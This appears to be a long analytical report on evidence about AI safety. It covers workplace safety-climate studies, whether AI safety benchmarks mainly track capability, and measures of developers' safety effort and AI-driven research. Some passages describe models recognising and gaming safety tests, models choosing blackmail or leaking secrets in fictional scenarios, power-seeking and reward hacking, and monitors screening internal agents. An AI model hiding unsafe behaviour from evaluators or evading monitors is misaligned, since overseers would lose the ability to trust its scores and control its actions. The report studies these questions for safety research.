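The strength of the link also varies widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may not go with fewer injuries. The most consistent predictor was whether employees thought management was committed to safety, which correlated −0.30 with later injuries. Groups that rated their safety procedures highly had slightly more injuries afterwards, although this result came from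 four samples with 96 groups and could easily be chance. If the same holds at AI developers, outsiders would learn less from a long safety policy than from whether staff believe their managers would delay a launch.

Climate scores also go out of date. Their link to later injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, and the average period was only about nine months.

Geczik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, analysed surveys of US fire departments. The first round, in 2017 and 2018, included 22,719 people from 275 departments. Departments that scored ten points higher out of 100 for management commitment had about 18% lower odds of injury among their staff. But the survey covered injuries in the previous 12 months, so even a sample this large can't show whether the commitment or the lower injury rate came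 first. In the second round, from 2019 and 2020, the paper highlights a link with management commitment only in volunteer departments, where just 34 people had been hurt.

### Fires and leaks at chemical plants

Most safety climate research counts injuries such as cuts, falls and broken bones, which are very different from the accidents people worry about with AI. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied more similar incidents, namely fires, chemical releases and property damage at a multinational manufacturer. In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites rated 12 statements about process safety, which means keeping dangerous chemicals under control. The researchers compared each site's average answers with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after.

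Tidiness was the best predictor of these incidents. Sites where employees agreed that routine housekeeping was good had fewer minor fires and explosions in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer of the more serious environmental incidents that the researchers could analyse (−0.42). Sites that corrected safety problems promptly also had fewer of both, with correlations of −0.34 and −0.29.

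Most of the other statements had no clear relation to incidents. These included statements about whether operators could shut down equipment when a safety device failed and whether managers focused on process safety in their inspections. Both practices are close to what high-reliability researchers recommend. Payne and colleagues suggest that the sites were too alike for these answers to matter. The company had a strong safety record, and if operators can stop the process at nearly every site, that ability cannot explain why some sites have more incidents than others.

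The positive results also need some caution. The researchers correlated each of 12 statements with each of 24 counts of incidents, which gave 288 correlations. At the usual 5% standard, about 14 would be expected to look significant by chance alone, and 15 were significant. These were probably not all due to chance, because all 15 were in the expected direction and 14 involved housekeeping or prompt correction. But only five concerned incidents after the survey. The researchers also report no adjustment for the size of the site, and a large site may be both untidier and more likely to have a fire.

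### Attempts to change the climate

A randomised trial, in which researchers choose by lot which workplaces will try to improve their safety climate, is the best way to find out whether climate prevents accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions of all kinds. Only 16 were randomised trials. Another 30 compared workplaces that changed something with others that did not, before and after the change, and 54 followed accidents over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality. Their search ended in July 2015, so the review does not cover later studies.

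Engineering controls, which remove a hazard or put a barrier between it and the worker, worked best, especially when nobody had to decide to use them. A guard fixed to a saw protects a tired worker who would have forgotten to put on gloves. Combining several measures also worked fairly well, particularly if engineering was among them. Laws and inspections had smaller effects but can reach whole industries. Safety training did little on its own.

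Attempts to improve safety climate, for example by training managers to talk about safety, had modest effects over short periods. Limited evidence suggested that more intensive counselling had a strong effect over a longer period. The reviewers define culture as the deeper assumptions that newcomers absorb, but the findings they highlight are about climate. A company might improve its survey scores without changing those assumptions.

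Supporters of the culture claim can answer that somebody has to decide to buy the guard. Payne and colleagues argue that in chemical plants without a good safety climate, workers are less likely to speak up about problems that better engineering could solve, and managers are less likely to pay for the solution. If so, some of the credit that studies give to engineering belongs to culture. But a good culture is not the only way to get a guard, since a regulator can require one at a company whose managers would never have chosen it.

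Experiments on supervisors support the claim more directly. In 2002 the psychologist Dov Zohar reported on one at a maintenance centre, where researchers asked workers how often their supervisors had talked to them about safety and gave some supervisors the results each week. Those supervisors then talked about safety more. Their teams had fewer minor injuries and wore earplugs more often, and their safety climate scores rose.

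In a randomised field study that Zohar and a colleague published in 2014, supervisors in one group had two feedback sessions about whether they brought up safety as well as production in everyday conversation. Their teams' climate scores and separate safety audit results improved over the following weeks, while the control group's stayed much the same. This is good evidence that supervisors can change the climate around them within months. The evidence about accidents is weaker, because the 2014 study measured audits and behaviour and the 2002 study counted minor injuries. Neither intervention tried to change the priorities of top management, where the IAEA's advisers think safety culture starts.

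### Hospitals and the surgical checklist

Hospitals have tried harder than most organisations to copy high-reliability practices. One hospital programme trained staff to report anything unusual, held regular safety meetings and appointed specialists to follow up the reports. It reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. These events were departures from the normal standard of care that caused a patient more than minor temporary harm.

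That would be a remarkable success, but there was no comparison group, and other changes in medicine over those nine years might have reduced harm anyway. The organisation's own staff also decided which events departed from the standard of care. They could have unintentionally become stricter or more lenient over time, and a target of zero would encourage leniency.

The surgical checklist has a much larger body of evidence. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's version pause at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation, and to discuss what might go wrong. The checklist is meant partly to change culture, by giving nurses a routine opportunity to correct surgeons. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major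 complications from 11% to 7%.

A later study in Ontario, led by David Urbach, found almost no benefit. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could have been due to chance.

There are several ways to reconcile the two results. The first study compared each hospital only with its own past, so part of the improvement may have had other causes. Ontario's patients started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario study also could not rule out a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death. The explanation most relevant to safety culture is that the eight hospitals chose to take part and had help from the researchers, whereas Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.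 They reported using it in nearly every operation, but a team can tick every box without having the discussion the checklist is meant to prompt.

### Missing injuries and rare catastrophes

Nearly all these studies depend on recorded accidents. A US government audit in 2009, cited by Beus and colleagues, suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported because employees fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. Suppose a factory with a good safety climate has 50 injuries and its staff report 80% of them, while a factory with a bad one has 100 and its staff report a third. The official figures will be 40 and 33, so the more dangerous factory will look safer.

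In that example, under-reporting hides the benefit of a good climate, but it could also make a benefit appear where none exists. Employees who are afraid to report an injury may be just as afraid to criticise their managers in a survey, even an anonymous one, so their workplace will have high scores and few recorded injuries. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and it probably differs between companies.

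A company can also record its injuries accurately and still miss the danger of a catastrophe. In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. That rate mostly reflected hazards such as falls, and was little guide to whether alarms worked or whether the plant could contain its chemicals. An independent panel also criticised excessive workloads, according to Payne and colleagues, who used some of the panel's survey questions in their own study.

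In the months before the explosion at Texas City, consultants surveyed and interviewed staff and found widespread fear of a serious accident. Asking employees about safety gave managers a better warning than counting injuries did. As at NASA before Challenger, the organisation was warned but did not fix the problem in time.

One survey at one refinery can't show how well climate predicts catastrophes in general, and the statistical studies add little evidence. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of just −0.08 between group climate and later injuries in studies that counted only injuries serious enough for official records. That figure comes from two samples with 50 groups, so the true link could be much stronger or absent. Payne and colleagues left out the most serious class of incident, such as property damage above $150,000, because there were too few cases.

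### Would the results hold at AI developers?

A factory worker who ignores a safety rule may lose a finger. An accident at an AI developer would mostly harm people outside the company, so staff have less personal reason to be careful. Hospitals are a closer comparison than factories in this respect, because the patient suffers the harm.

There are also too few AI developers for this kind of statistical study. Researchers would need about 134 separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24, and far fewer companies than that train the most capable models. Researchers could survey teams within each company, but those teams share the same senior managers, and it would often be unclear which team was responsible for an accident. Serious accidents are also rare, so most groups would have none, whatever their safety climate.

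A climate survey would still be cheap, and developers could use an existing universal one now instead of waiting for one designed for AI. Jiang and colleagues found that industry-specific surveys predicted safe behaviour better than universal ones, but predicted accidents no better after adjusting for the industry's risk and the timing of the survey. A universal survey would also let developers compare their results with those of other industries. The findings on timing suggest repeating the survey at least once a year, and a sharp fall in the score for management commitment would deserve an explanation even if no accident had happened.

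The trials also suggest that developers should not spend all their effort on attitudes. The nearest equivalent of a fixed guard on a saw might be a test computer with no internet connection, which limits the damage from a careless experiment even if the researcher forgets a rule. The comparison is imperfect because a saw stays the same, whereas a more capable model may get past a barrier that held an earlier one. Developers would have to keep testing their barriers and rely on staff to report the first signs that one was failing.

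## Testing whether safety research advances safety or only capability

To keep its safeguards ahead of its models, a developer has to know which research improves the safeguards. This is hard to judge because the same work often makes a model both safer and more capable. A company could report better safety scores every year only because its models were becoming more capable.

### Measuring both effects of a method

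Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers who claim to have made a model safer to report how much their method improves both a safety score and general capabilities, using a stand-in for capabilities such as accuracy at recognising images. In their example, model B improves on the starting model, A, only in its safety score, while model C improves on A in both safety score and capability. They call C's extra capability a capabilities externality because it is a side effect of work meant to improve safety. C may well be safer than A overall, but its safety score can't establish that, since greater capability can also do harm.

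Their worked case is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on, so that it can stop or call a person. They plotted this ability against accuracy for a range of image-recognition models, and the more accurate models were generally better at spotting anomalies too. A safety method therefore has to beat that trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of accuracy normally brings half a point of anomaly detection:

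| Model | Accuracy | Anomaly detection | Detection expected at that accuracy | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| C | 80 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

C spots more anomalies than A, but no more than any other model with the same accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot includes real methods that resemble B, so research can improve this kind of safety without much gain in capability.

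They also speak loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio. Comparing a model with the trend is more useful, because a ratio depends on arbitrary units. For example, nobody can say whether a five-point gain in anomaly detection is worth a ten-point gain in accuracy.

### Human preferences as a capabilities externality

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example of a capabilities externality is training on human preferences. People compare a model's answers to requests such as summarising an article or writing code, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Since users prefer clever assistants, the model becomes more capable as well as less toxic. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that researchers often describe this as teaching "human values" when it mostly teaches the model to do tasks well. They would prefer work on values that do not depend on the task, such as friendship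 and pleasure.

They treat truthfulness similarly, dividing it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%, and an honest one asserts only what it believes. Greater accuracy is a gain in capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

Capability research can also improve safety. Training on large amounts of general data makes models more capable and better at handling unusual inputs, and an agent that understands the world better may cause fewer unintended side effects.

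Some researchers say they need more capable models to study some safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected problems to study, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to others. This is a good answer for a university laboratory but less helpful to a leading AI company, which builds the more capable models that others are waiting to use.

### How the 2024 study worked

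Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the same idea to benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. If scores on a safety benchmark simply follow general ability, a developer can raise its score by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The word suggests deceit, but they say it can also happen more innocently, when people assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes must be safety research.

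Their method has four steps:

1. They ran 27 base models, which had learned only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which had further training to follow instructions, on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This gave a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
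3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.
4. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the models' order on the safety benchmark with their order by capabilities score.

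An invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks shows the calculation:

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | −1.8 | 30 | 70 |
| Q | 50 | 30 | −0.8 | 45 | 40 |
| R | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| T | 80 | 80 | 2.1 | 70 | 50 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first principal component gives both the same weight, so the capabilities score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. If no models tie, the Spearman correlation for *m* models is

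*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only Q and R are out of order, so Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 0.9. On resistance to attack, Σ*d*² is 24 and *ρ* is −0.2. Ren and colleagues would write these as 90% and −20%, and would conclude that the truthfulness test mostly measures capability.

### Results for the models of 2024

The table shows some of the results. A positive figure means more capable models scored as safer, and a negative figure means they scored as less safe.

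| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers to questions and follow-ups that an AI grader likes | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer to a rival model's | 62.1% | not tested |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
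| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written prompts | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |
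| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another among chat models, so MT-Bench is at least as close to general capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability.

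The ETHICS result raises a difficulty for the 2022 proposal. Hendrycks, who helped build the benchmark, had recommended teaching models lasting human values instead of task preferences, yet ETHICS scores correlated with capability even more closely than MT-Bench scores did. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave, but they warn against relying on that distinction without checking the correlations with capability.

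A small change in scoring can decide the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, correlated 95.5% with accuracy among chat models, because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and whose stated confidence is always 60% is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). A model that is right 95% of the time but whose stated confidence is always 80% is badly calibrated, yet it gets a better score of 0.07 (0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05). A measure that left out the second term correlated only 20.1% with accuracy.

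Ren and colleagues found that their conclusions generally held for base models too, but the table shows exceptions. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs changes sign. The link between capability and giving in to jailbreaks is much weaker among chat models, possibly because their extra training taught them to refuse harmful requests. The main analysis covered only models that anyone could download, and by the study's own measure they were well behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The findings describe the models of 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training techniques change.

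### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation across models does not show what any particular method does. If a new technique added ten points to every model's truthfulness score without changing its capabilities, the order of the models and the correlation would stay the same. The technique would improve only safety, even though the benchmark is classified in the study as prone to safetywashing.

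Ren and colleagues recognise that researchers can avoid this problem by testing one model before and after applying a method. They doubt that researchers will keep doing so. Early work on how well image-recognition models handle corrupted pictures used scores that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later work dropped them. This is a reason to design benchmarks that are hard to game, but testing a method still requires Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements, not a correlation across models.

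The criticism of GPQA has a similar weakness. Its creators offered it for experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Such an experiment would test whether a method helps the supervisor reach the right answer, whereas a model's own score on the questions measures the model's knowledge. Ren and colleagues reply that, in practice, much oversight research has become work on improving answers to mathematics and science questions.

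A safety improvement is still useful when it comes from greater capability. A hospital benefits when its new system makes fewer factual errors, whether the developer calls the work safety or capability. Ren and colleagues do not deny this; their argument is about where to put effort. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of their study, advises working on the problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. Ren and colleagues also count it as a success when a safety technique makes a property start to improve with scale. A high correlation between a benchmark and capability can therefore mean either that the benchmark was never about safety or that researchers have largely solved the problem it measures.

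Ren and colleagues add that overall risk may not fall as models improve, because more capable models are also more useful to people who want to build weapons. That is probably right, but it concerns misuse. The WMDP result is also close to true by definition, since models score worse on that benchmark the more they know. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, the same ability can make a model a good chemistry tutor and help someone cause harm. On the tests closest to accidents, more capable models repeated fewer misconceptions but echoed users' opinions more. Ren and colleagues themselves expect more capable systems to cause fewer random accidents. Their study is therefore weak support for the view that capability gains make accidents more likely.

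### When a low correlation is noise

As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures safety, because a test that produced random scores would also have one. Their sample is also small, so chance could have affected the results considerably. With 26 independent models, the measured correlation of 28.5% for CrowS-Pairs would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −14% to 62%. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the chat models came from one family, Qwen-1.5, and so were not independent.

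Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that correlations between benchmark scores changed as they added models. They ran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on a general knowledge test across nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. That share also seemed to trade off against results on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two was −0.64 across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation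 of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Scoring rules also affected these results. A program that called every record in R-Judge unsafe would get 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but it was one of the weakest models in the comparison and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the model's apparent safety may have come from its inability to complete the tasks.

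### Repeating the comparison on newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and kept 48 for the main analysis. They tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't, including those for bias and for refusal of harmful requests. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks with the same label, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

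This broadly supports the 2024 study and raises another problem. If two tests of bias disagree, a developer can pick the one that makes its model look better. Desai and colleagues do not call the benchmarks bad, since bias may have several aspects that need separate tests.

Their clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for reporting a part of BBQ that mostly measures capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy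 was often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

The two studies do not fully agree about BBQ. In 2024, only scores on questions with enough information to answer closely tracked capability, while scores on questions like the one about Maria and John had a correlation of −37.3% with capability among chat models. Newer models or different scoring might explain the difference.

Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is graded can influence its ranking of models more than its subject does. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those graded by another AI model tended to rank models alike, whatever they were meant to measure. A safety benchmark may therefore look independent of capability partly because its grader differs from those used in capability tests.

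Wang and colleagues found no consistent relation between capability and two other kinds of safe behaviour. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 at first and 0.34 in the larger group. Both changes could be due to chance, but neither result suggests that capability alone determines how safely a model behaves.

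The developer seemed to matter more. After Wang and colleagues allowed for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half on resisting jailbreaks. This is some of the most direct evidence that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability. It does not show which choices matter, and a developer with a strong safety culture could differ from its rivals in many other ways. The study also included only a few models from each developer.

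### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Navaie is concerned that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, which would make the scores unreliable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of risky situations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does three-quarters of the time. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1%, and the developer will report a fivefold improvement.

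Measuring the correlation with capability could make this mistake worse. If more capable models recognise more tests, their safety scores will rise with capability, and researchers who follow the advice of Ren and colleagues would conclude that capability progress is already solving the problem and work on something else. That advice applies only to benchmarks that capture the property they are meant to measure, and it is hard to know which ones do when a model can recognise tests.

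Testing a method on a single model can also mislead. A method that mainly taught a model to recognise safety tests would raise the model's safety score without changing its general capabilities, so the model would look exactly like Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence from outside the benchmark, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

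## How much safety work AI developers do, and how fast it moves

Benchmarks are meant to measure what safety research achieves. Another way to judge whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities is to count what goes into it, such as papers, staff, money and computing power. These counts are easier to understand than correlations between test scores, but they depend heavily on what people classify as safety work.

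### Papers, staff and money

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that there were fifty papers on general capabilities for every paper on AI safety, which would make safety about 2% of the total. They proposed that at least 30% of a developer's research scientists work on safety, and thought this minimum might have to rise as AI became more powerful. They did not derive the 30% from an estimate of how much work safety needs, so it is best understood as a round number that would mean a large increase.

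In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, also estimated that about 2% of AI research papers published from 2017 to 2022 were on safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated 1% to 3% in the journal *Science* the same year. These estimates may draw on the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are accurate.

Even if 2% is right, not all of the other 98% of papers made AI more capable. A paper that uses AI to find diseased crops in photographs is neither safety research nor an advance in general capabilities. Companies also keep much of their capability research secret. If half of the non-safety papers were no longer published, safety's share would rise from 2% to almost 4% without anyone doing more safety research.

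Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. A worldwide total cannot show whether any one developer meets the 30% proposal, and a developer's own figure would depend on what it counts as safety research. Suppose a company has 1,000 research scientists. Sixty study alignment, 90 build filters against misuse, and 150 make models more accurate and better at following instructions. Safety's share is 6% if the company counts only the alignment researchers, 15% if it adds the people who build filters, and 30% if it counts all three groups. The third group's work would probably also raise capabilities, so the company could reach 30% largely by safetywashing.

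There is even less information about spending. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, but companies' accounts do not normally list safety research separately. Evidence on how far AI is automating AI research is similarly limited. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the observatory, says in *When AI Builds AI* that this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

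### One week of computing power

One of those voluntary releases, on computing power (compute), was *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

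News reports disagree about what the 12% measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also describe it as the share that went to safety in one type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of all AI research compute used by AI-driven research. The first reading is probably right because three outlets give it, although they were all summarising the same post.

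When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called its figures conservative. It also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Safety research can therefore have a much higher share of staff than of compute. The week measured may also have been unusual. If a large training run was under way, safety's share would have fallen even if safety researchers used as much compute as usual.

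### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

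The promise was also smaller than it sounded. The words "to date" fixed the amount at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company went on acquiring more. It was also unclear whether OpenAI meant to reserve a fifth of that capacity for four years, or to spread a fifth of one year's supply over the four. If its capacity had doubled every year, the team's share would have been:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
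|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, reserved for four years | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of one year's supply, spread over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise even if the share of its compute that went to safety fell every year. The 20% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research compute and excludes the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers.

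### Time to test a model

How long developers test a model before release is another rough measure of safety effort, and at OpenAI it seems to have fallen sharply. The company said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after the model finished training in 2022. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of the company's o3 model had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

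These periods are not quite comparable, because the six months included time to fix what testers found, while the report about o3 concerned how long some testers had access. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible for hazards that developers already know how to test for, but automated tests are less likely to find behaviour that nobody anticipated.

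Time before release also matters less if a developer uses the model internally first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. Its staff were using unreleased models to speed up their research. A model that writes and runs code inside a company could cause an accident there before release, so tests for this hazard need to come before internal use.

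Outside reviewers may find it hard to keep up with this pace. The Indian Express described an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published its findings on 5 November, only weeks after Anthropic's newest model finished training in September or October.

### How much AI research AI does

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety research could fall behind even if a developer keeps its share of staff and compute constant. Anthropic's September post included a prototype measure of such automation, the R&D Automation Index. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

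Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned levels describing AI's role. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the research was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

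The rise is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic used its own models as judges for the index, and they could share a bias in favour of their own contribution. The 26% also covers AI research as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Claude leads more of the capability work than of the safety work.

The index does not measure speed either. Even if the 26% referred to working hours, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

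METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. People remained in control of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate concerns the newest model, whereas the 1.9 figure covers about a year. But the gap between the two figures is wide enough to suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them, or that producing more work does not improve models proportionally.

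Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

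In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Faster research also gives developers more to supervise. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screened each action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. The low rate of blocked actions could equally mean that the agents rarely attempted anything dangerous or that the monitor missed a lot.

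### Automating safety research

AI can speed up safety research as well. The Next Web reports on a safety project from April 2026 in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. A broader test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten kinds of bad behaviour:

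- echoing a user's mistaken belief
- stating things the model privately knows to be false
- making claims that a source does not support
- answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty
- complying with harmful requests disguised as something else
- following instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- seeking power it does not need
- exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal
- letting someone's demographic group influence what it writes
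- revealing private information

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results from the three to five benchmarks for each problem with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general capabilities.

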